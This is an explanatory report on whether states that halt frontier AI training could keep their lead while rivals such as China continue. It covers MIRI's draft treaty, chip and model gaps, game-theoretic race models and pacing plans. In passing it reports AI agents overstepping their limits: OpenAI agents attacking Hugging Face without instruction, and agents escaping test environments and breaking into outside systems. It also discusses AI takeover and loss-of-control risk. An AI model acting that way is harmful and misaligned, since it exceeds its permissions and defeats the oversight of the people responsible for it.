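# Whether states that halt frontier AI can hold back while rivals keep developing it

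## What a partial halt is and where the rivals stand

In a partial halt, some states (the halting states) stop training more capable general-purpose AI systems while at least one other state (an outsider) continues. As of December 2026, no state has halted. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies backed a call for slower development, and President Donald Trump answered that the United States must not lose its lead over China. If a group of states did halt, how long they could hold back would depend on how far behind the outsiders were at the start and how fast those outsiders could advance.

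Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In 2026, American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make these systems, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind. Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. People propose a halt mainly because they fear losing control of such a system.

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, and an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the same capacity. Developers first pre-train a model on very large datasets, then post-train it to sharpen particular abilities. In the past, post-training has used much less compute than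 pre-training.

Developers can also gain capability from each other's models. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Another is to use a model with open weights, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

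### Halting and pacing

Most of what analysts wrote on this subject in 2026 concerns pacing, which is milder than a halt. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI. A halt stops frontier research and development, except for any small or specialised work the rules permit.

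Halting and pacing (slowing down without stopping) need separate treatment because a lead lasts longer under pacing. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and the outsider keeps its present speed. If the leader stops, the outsider catches up in seven months. If the leader continues at half speed, the lead shrinks by half a month each month and lasts fourteen months. Both figures hold only if the outsider's speed doesn't depend on the leader's, which is doubtful because some of that speed comes from imitation. A leader that paces can also speed up again more easily, since its research teams and methods are still in working order. An argument that the United States can safely pace its development therefore doesn't by itself show that it can safely halt, and several of the existing arguments are only about pacing.

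A third policy, often confused with these two, is for companies to keep building at full speed but safety-test finished models for longer before releasing them. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, treats this separately from pacing because delaying a release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

### What a halt would freeze

For a halt proper there is at least one detailed text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft sorts activities mainly by the amount of compute they use:

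| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, aimed at models older than the agreement | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed after approval, under monitoring and with approved methods |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored facilities |
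| Everyday use of existing models | Continues |

The limit on training compute is below what existing frontier models used. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about thirty as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Halting states would therefore keep the frontier systems they already had, but they could not train equally capable ones from scratch. The separate limit on post-training would keep them from getting around this by continuing to improve old models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and they aim only to prevent large modifications.

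The limit on clusters makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would take them about a week. Someone cheating with a single hidden cluster just under the limit would need about two years to complete one forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, even if the chips never idled. Parties to the agreement would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Each monitored training run would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side could refuse.

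Better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. It covers research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into techniques that would undermine verification, such as training spread across many scattered sites. It does not restrict narrow applications, and self-driving vehicles and medical technology may receive supervised exemptions from the 10^24 ceiling.

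Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They wrote it to cover every country, arguing that development would otherwise continue elsewhere. If only some states adopted its terms, they would give up new general models and the research behind them while others continued, but they could keep using the AI that existed when they signed.

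### The gap in models

Nearly everyone has China in mind as the outsider. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, across dozens of tests. Both figures measure only the time between an American model first reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it.

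Epoch dates models by their public release, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April after internal use and testing, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it at once, the gap is six months by release date but nine by completion date. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and it adds about two months to Epoch's figure to account for this. The addition is one writer's estimate, since outsiders rarely learn when a model was finished, but release dates do seem to understate the gap.

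Single results can suggest a much narrower gap. In late summer 2026, Z.ai reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code, and that Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that nobody had independently verified the scores and that CyberGym was one of several measures of hacking skill. Averages over many tests are a better guide to general capability, though a government that had halted development might care a great deal if a rival outside the halt caught up in one dangerous skill.

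People who give similar estimates of the American lead disagree about whether it is large enough to allow a slowdown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. Others think a lead of about that size leaves room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and no one had a clear answer.

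### The gap in chips

The American lead in compute is larger than the lead in models, but the ratios people cite measure different things, and writers often use one in place of another.

The figure of about 9 to 1 comes from Parrack and compares the two countries' total AI compute, including chips that serve customers as well as chips that train new models. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investor newsletter, relays an Epoch estimate that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 and China less than 10%, a similar ratio of more than 7 to 1. The US share is growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker, so a chip count overstates its share of computing power.

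The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the 16 to 1 ratio, which compares only the top American labs with the Chinese labs. The Chinese labs' total includes compute they rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. If this ratio and the national one are both right, the leading American labs hold a bigger share of their country's compute than the leading Chinese labs do of theirs. 80,000 Hours applies the 16 to 1 ratio to the two countries as wholes, which nearly doubles the national advantage Parrack reports.

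Parrack also compares one leading American lab with one Chinese counterpart and finds a smaller American advantage, roughly 3.5 to 1. This matters because rival companies do not share chips, secrets or training runs, so three American labs cannot do what one lab three times the size could. If China pooled its compute in a single national project while American companies stayed separate, the contest would be closer than the national totals suggest.

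The right ratio to use depends on the policy. Under pacing, the United States keeps training, so its surplus of chips lets it slow down and still match a Chinese programme. Under a halt, it trains nothing new with that surplus. The outsider's speed then depends on its own chips and methods, and the ratio mainly indicates how quickly the halting states could recover if they restarted.

### The dispute of September 2026 and what followed

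The public argument over slowing down began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

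In a passage of the essay that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also wanted to enlarge that lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes his support for tighter restrictions on the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he dismissed the safety warnings as a "sick conspiracy". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut the country out of global governance. That reading was plausible, since Amodei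 had tied slower development at home to fewer chips for China.

Within two weeks the governments were nonetheless talking. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI of every kind. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The dialogue produced no ban on superintelligence in the strict sense.

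Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) on a November speech by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He said the dialogue was for giving prompt warnings about serious incidents and exchanging good practice in testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Nothing either government announced that autumn limits what it may train.

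Positions on a halt barely changed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wanted Congress to go further by urgently pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

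## The case that restraint cannot last while a rival advances

People who hold this view expect halting states to resume development as soon as an outsider is close to overtaking them, and think they'd be right to. A lead of a few months soon disappears once the leader stops. If the outsider then builds superintelligence first, it may gain an irreversible advantage, and it can't credibly promise beforehand not to use it. A government that believes this will treat any halt as temporary from the day it signs.

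### Who makes the argument

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave the short version in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. He also said that AI companies should slow down if they want to, which fits badly with the first remark, since a voluntary slowdown would cost some of the same edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter about what a Chinese lead would mean. "Nothing else would matter," he said, in a remark quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

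In the press article *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He thinks a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan endangers both.

John Strand, who owns an information security company, says in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that restraint can work only when each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". He expects a country that adopts limits alone to find them very hard to maintain. Martin, who used to help run the US Treasury committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, says in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

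Even executives who favour caution consider a delay of weeks significant. *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times reports that when Anthropic delayed training a new model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the seven-month American lead over China.

The argument that a short lead can become a lasting advantage usually depends on AI doing AI research. Suppose a state's systems can design better successors with little human help, and each improvement speeds up the next. A rival three months behind when this begins may still be three months behind a year later, but the gap in capability would be much larger because each month would bring far more progress. The leader might use that gap to disable the rival's programme or its weapons. Bauschard (2026), in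 *The Race to What?*, objects that nobody has shown how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. This is a fair objection to treating the advantage as certain, but a government could abandon a halt merely because it thought the advantage likely enough.

### The commitment problem

The study of war offers a precise version of the claim that no rival can bind itself. War harms both sides, so in principle they should prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational states from reaching one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem: a bargain that both sides prefer to war may be impossible because one of them would later gain by breaking it and no authority exists to enforce it.

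His model of preventive war has a rising state A and a declining state B, which divide something worth 1 in every period. A would win a war with probability p₁ now and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. Once A is stronger it will demand a larger share, and B will have to accept any demand that leaves it no worse off than fighting. B can foresee this. Even if A concedes everything in the first period, B does better by attacking at once whenever

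δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now.

Suppose, for illustration, that A's chance of victory rises from 0.3 to 0.6, δ is 0.9, and B's cost of war is 2. The stream of payoffs is worth 10 today. If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, it gets at most 1 in the first period and 0.2 in each later one, a total worth 2.8 today. A permanent split that gave B 0.6 each period would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, which is better for both than war. But from the second period A could take 0.8, and B could not stop it.

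In this model, both sides judge each other's strength and motives correctly. B fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", rather than an attack. He gives the example of 1914, when Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avert a preventive attack by Germany and Austria. A stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there anyway, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this logic alone caused the war, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

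In a partial halt, the outsider is the rising state. Unlike B, the declining state, the halting states can resume development instead of going to war. Resuming is usually far less damaging than war, so a smaller expected loss of power would lead them to do it. An outsider could promise to share superintelligence or never to use it for coercion, but nobody could enforce that promise once it had the system. Johnson rejected the idea of a transnational agency to regulate AI.

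Ordinary agreements often survive without an enforcer because cheats expect retaliation later. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this can fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would prefer peace to a gunfight. Whoever is shot dead can't retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings protects neither of them. Superintelligence would create the same commitment problem if it let its owner disable rivals permanently. It could also be described as a prize that can't be divided, and Powell (2006) argues that scholars should treat indivisible stakes as commitment problems too, rather than as a separate explanation for war.

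Fearon does say that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. An outsider might do the equivalent by surrendering chips or opening its data centres to inspectors. The argument is therefore strongest when the outsider makes no such concessions.

### The security dilemma

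The commitment problem can arise even when everyone's motives are known. States may also fail to cooperate because each is unsure what the other will do, even if both would be content with things as they are. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters work together, they catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions will go after a rabbit himself. Among states, this problem is made worse by what Jervis calls the security dilemma, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe.

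Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that can't has to react to the first ambiguous sign. He illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People now disagree about superintelligence in much the same way, and Bessent's remark resembles the supporters' argument.

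In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis says the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Frontier AI meets the second condition poorly, because the same general model can find software flaws to repair or exploit them.

Chinese leaders may also not see an American halt as restraint. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports for the Global Times that Chinese experts think the American camps for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. If Chinese leaders share this view, a halt accompanied by tighter chip controls would give them little reason to slow down.

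The argument is weaker when it leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis gives an example from 1903, when a British army memo assessed a proposed railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that building was better on balance. It did not consider the case in which neither built, and Jervis says this strongly biased the analysis. Johnson likewise compared continued development only with a halt that China ignores. This omission matters less once a state outside the halt has actually refused to join.

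### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how much safety rivals would give up to finish first. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

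A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions.

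When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. This is just low enough that the second team won't find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and compete. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster. It takes no risk if its lead is 1 or more.

For two teams, the authors' formulas give these chances of disaster:

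| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table. When knowledge is private, only weak teams gamble, and they seldom win, but when it is public, even a strong leader gambles if a rival is close behind. More information is not always worse, though. In the bottom row, where enmity is low and precautions matter a lot relative to capability, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

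Halting states will want to watch a rival outside the halt closely, but if they discover that it has nearly caught up, they may restart in a hurry and with few precautions. They can stay calm if they find that their lead is still wide.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some team always builds the AI and each team chooses its level of safety only once, so the model can't show whether a halt would last. The researchers themselves suggest that teams could make agreements to escape a dangerous equilibrium.

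A more recent race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute includes pausing. As The New Indian Express describes it, in one of the four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for an agreement both sides would rationally accept. Subversion ends when the laggard comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought. Cutting the laggard's chip supply doesn't end it, which counts against relying on export controls alone to protect a pause.

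### When resuming would be worth the risk

A government in a halt would have to weigh the danger of losing the race against the danger of running it. By the simplest rule, it should resume when

(fall in the chance that the rival gets there first) × (loss if it does) > (added chance of catastrophe) × (loss from catastrophe)

The comparison resembles the one that each team makes in Armstrong and colleagues' model when it considers cutting its safety a little.

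In this example with invented numbers, humanity permanently losing control to an AI counts as a loss of 100, and a rival's superintelligence that stays under the rival's control counts as a loss of 50. If the halt continues over some fixed period, the rival has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, and otherwise nobody builds it. If the halting state resumes development, the rival's chance over the same period falls to 10%, the state has a 60% chance of building it first, and there is a 30% chance that nobody does. If the state does build it first, there is a 10% chance that the system escapes control.

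Resuming lowers the rival's chance by 30 points, an expected gain of 0.30 × 50 = 15. It also adds a 6% chance of catastrophe (60% × 10%), an expected loss of 0.06 × 100 = 6. The gain is larger than the loss, so the state should resume.

The calculation treats the two systems very differently. The state's own superintelligence might escape control, while the rival's always obeys the rival.

### Whether the winner would control what it built

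The main objection to this argument is that it assumes the winner would control what it built. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength, he asks, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?" The Business Times reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which is trying to build such systems, wrote in November that even perfectly aligned AI (AI with the goals its makers intended) "may also be beyond our control". In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette.

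Suppose, then, that the rival's system would be exactly as hard to control as the halting state's own. A win for the rival now costs 50 if it keeps control and 100 if it doesn't. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the comparison becomes:

| Chance that either system escapes control | Gain from making the rival less likely to win | Cost of the state's own added risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
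| 10% | 16.5 | 6 | Resume |
| 33⅓% | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 40% | 21 | 24 | Stay halted |
| 100% | 30 | 60 | Stay halted |

If a superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, the case for resuming is slightly stronger than before, because a rival's victory now also carries a risk of catastrophe. Above one in three, maintaining the halt is the better choice. If escape is certain, the chance of catastrophe is 40% under the halt and 70% if the state resumes, because resuming makes it more likely that somebody builds a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to stop is therefore about how likely anyone is to keep control.

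One good answer from supporters of racing is that the rival may be more careless. If the rival's system would escape control 80% of the time and the state's own only 40%, the gain from resuming is 27 and the loss is 24, so the state should resume after all. This assumes the state would stay careful while hurrying to catch up, which Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to doubt.

Another argument against restraint is that the rival will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. Suppose the rival is certain to succeed if a state maintains its halt, and that resuming would give that state a 60% chance of getting there first. If the two systems would be equally hard to control, resuming is better unless loss of control is certain, in which case the two choices are equal. The case against restraint therefore depends heavily on how likely the rival is to succeed during a halt.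 If it would probably fail, or take many years, the halting states can wait at much less risk.

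## The case that the leading state can afford to slow down alone

A state that is far enough ahead might be able to slow down without letting its rival win. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States is in this position because its real advantage over China is its stock of chips, which gives it a lead in compute that he puts at several years. American models are only a few months ahead, and he warns that China could make up much of that overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets. He assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and asks only whether it is compatible with national security.

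### From chips to research speed

AI companies use compute to run experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the country with the most compute to keep an advantage in finding better methods because it can run more experiments.

Extra chips bring diminishing returns, since some experiments can't start until others have finished. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast, provided both have equally capable AI. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power a, then

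3.5^a = 1.9, so a = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

An exponent of 0.5 is a square root, so a lab needs roughly four times the compute to go twice as fast. By the same rule, a lab that gives up half its compute loses only about 30% of its speed. The table applies the square root to Parrack's American lab and assumes that the Chinese lab carries on as before:

| Research compute the American lab still uses | Speed compared with its own full speed | Speed compared with the Chinese lab |
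|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 76% | 1.4 times |
| 29% | 53% | Equal |
| 10% | 32% | 0.6 times |
| None | 0% | None |

Parrack suggests two ways to use this slack. The American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with 29% of its research compute and use the rest for safety and security. Or it could put 57% of that compute toward research, twice as much as the Chinese lab uses, and its lead would still grow. He adds that spare chips could run more copies of existing AI in the economy and the armed forces.

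All of this depends on one rough estimate, and the lower rows extrapolate far beyond it. A lab with a tenth of its compute might not be able to train a frontier model at all. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the measured gap. If American labs did research nearly twice as fast, their models should pull further ahead every month, yet the average gap is only about seven months. Copying by Chinese labs may partly explain why the gap is so small.

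Alternatively, more compute may give a fixed head start instead of a permanently higher speed. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same lead, halving a lab's compute would shorten its lead by a little over three months. The lab would lose those months once, then keep pace as long as its compute grew as fast as its rival's.

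The two conversions give different results if the American lab cuts its research compute to the Chinese lab's level. Under Parrack's rule, both labs then move at the same speed and the lead survives, while under IFP's scaling the American lab loses about six months, which is most of the present lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. That seems a safer reading of the evidence than Parrack's suggestion that the lead could stay the same or grow.

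### What a slower pace might save

Parrack also thinks that pacing could slow the United States little or not at all overall, because rushing causes accidents that lead to long delays. By his account, OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems, and the company notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity.

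This is plausible for a gentle slowdown. By the square-root rule, a lab that gives up 19% of its research compute still runs at 90% of full speed. It loses a little over a month of progress a year, and avoiding one long pause would make up for that. A lab that gives up 71% loses more than five months a year, probably more than OpenAI lost to the accidents. A slower lab would also have to use the time it gained to build better safeguards, since the same agents in the same test environments could escape however slowly the lab worked.

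Slowing down could also give American labs time to improve their security. Parrack says that they are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state, so at full speed they may be building models for China to steal. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, likewise argues that if American companies slowed their research and hurried to improve their security, they might have a larger lead once AI surpasses human ability.

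### How the lead could still slip away

One of three objections Parrack raises to his own argument is that China might pool its compute while American companies remain separate. He thinks that if China put half its compute into research, each leading American lab could match that with a small fraction of its own. As a rough check, suppose one lab holds a fifth of American compute and the United States has nine times as much compute as China. The lab would need 28% of its chips to match half of China's compute and 56% to match all of it. It could do either, but matching all of it would leave much less for safety.

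Another objection is that export controls might fail. If smuggling or looser rules doubled the Chinese lab's compute, the American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.75 times. At full effort, it would then do research only 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese lab, and it would need 57% of its compute to keep level instead of 29%. How far it can slow down therefore depends heavily on China remaining short of chips. This is why several supporters of pacing also want to widen the gap. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks, although they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

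The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, for instance by slowing more than it meant to. The AI Futures Project answers that the country can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Parrack estimates that the American lab at full speed would gain almost a month on its rival every month. But that estimate assumes both sides have equally capable AI. If China were ahead and its better models were doing much of its research, they would offset some or all of the American advantage in chips. A leader that planned to recover by speeding up would therefore need to do so before it lost the lead.

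### Plans for slowing down without an agreement

The AI Futures Project describes four ways the United States could slow its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap and admits that engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. A milder rule would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Inspectors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors.

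Instead of setting those minimums, the government could bar companies from using an AI in their research until nine months after it finished training. In the long run, the group prefers a limit on risk, with independent assessors inside each company. In its illustrative figures, advancing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit lowers this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group considers the danger enormous even under the best policy it can imagine without China's cooperation.

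*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later and more concrete plan, proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies could then use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. For a company that starts at 64%, the plan's example, the cap would leave about a quarter of its research compute and, by the square-root rule, about half its speed. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, but they expect that this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

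Smaller measures delay AI progress much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a waiting period before a company may use a new model to build better ones. The 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial", would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and all these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They suggest that a leader can stop training for a while and lose very little ground, but only because the pause barely slows its progress.

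Other writers focus more on what American politicians would accept. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the US lead is now large enough that Congress and the White House might restrain AI soon, with or without a deal with China. He wants them to prepare three tools and use them in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress companies may make at a time. If nobody prepares, he expects cruder measures, such as shutting down a lab or two. He also warns that companies could easily game limits on inputs. IFP would slow companies down only if automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, and would then encourage them to shift resources to safer work and to deploying existing AI more widely.

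The essay *America First* suggests that slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese labs learn from the American models. Its author calls this speculation.

### From pacing to a halt

Most of these plans let some frontier research continue. Leicht supports preparing to pace development but calls a pause a "blunder" because the country would later have to resume from a worse position.

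The square-root rule helps to explain why stopping completely sets a lab back so much more than slowing down. A lab that gives up 90% of its research compute keeps about a third of its speed, and it loses that third only when it gives up the last 10%. Suppose the American lead is seven months and the Chinese lab's speed never changes. After a year at 29% of its research compute, the American lab would still have its seven-month lead; after a year at 10%, it would have about two months left; and after a year's halt, it would be five months behind. For people who fear superintelligence, the same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that pacing is enough, because research continues even after a severe cut in compute.

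Parrack's other arguments don't all apply equally well to a halt. A halted lab avoids failed frontier training runs, but it makes no progress that a steadier pace could protect. Security matters even more under a halt, because if China steals the best American model on the first day, the whole lead is gone and the American lab can't rebuild it.

The compute advantage would still help a halted leader to recover, but recovery might take a long time. If the lab that is five months behind after a year's halt needs three months to reassemble its teams and restart training, it will be eight months behind by then. Moving 1.9 times as fast as its rival, it would need about nine more months to draw level. It would therefore be behind for about a year after deciding to resume, and if the rival reached superintelligence in that year, the extra chips would have come into use too late. The AI Futures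 Project is more hopeful about how far behind the lab would start. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, because it would have less to copy, so the two would be about level when the American lab decided to restart after a year.

How quickly the lab could restart would depend on whether the country had kept its chips, staff and skills ready. Chips are the easiest to keep ready, because companies could use them to serve customers during the halt, which would keep the data centres running and earning money. Skills are harder to preserve, especially if the halt also restricts research into better methods, as MIRI's draft would. Researchers might move to other work, and those who stayed would fall behind on methods that the outsider was still improving.

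Governments have struggled with a similar problem in defence. ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod* compares industrial readiness to insurance because a state pays to keep factories ready and workers trained for a war that may never come, and no democracy likes paying for this. The United States spent $6 billion over four years on artillery production and still didn't have enough. Keeping a frontier research team together without letting it do frontier research could be just as unpopular.

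Staying ready to resume would also make the halt more dangerous to end. The AI Futures Project describes compute that builds up during a slowdown as "dry tinder", because developers could put it all back into research at once and set off a very fast advance. For an agreement between the United States and China, the group has proposed a system of mutually assured compute destruction. A state that halts alone could hardly use that remedy, since it would be destroying the chips it planned to use to catch up.

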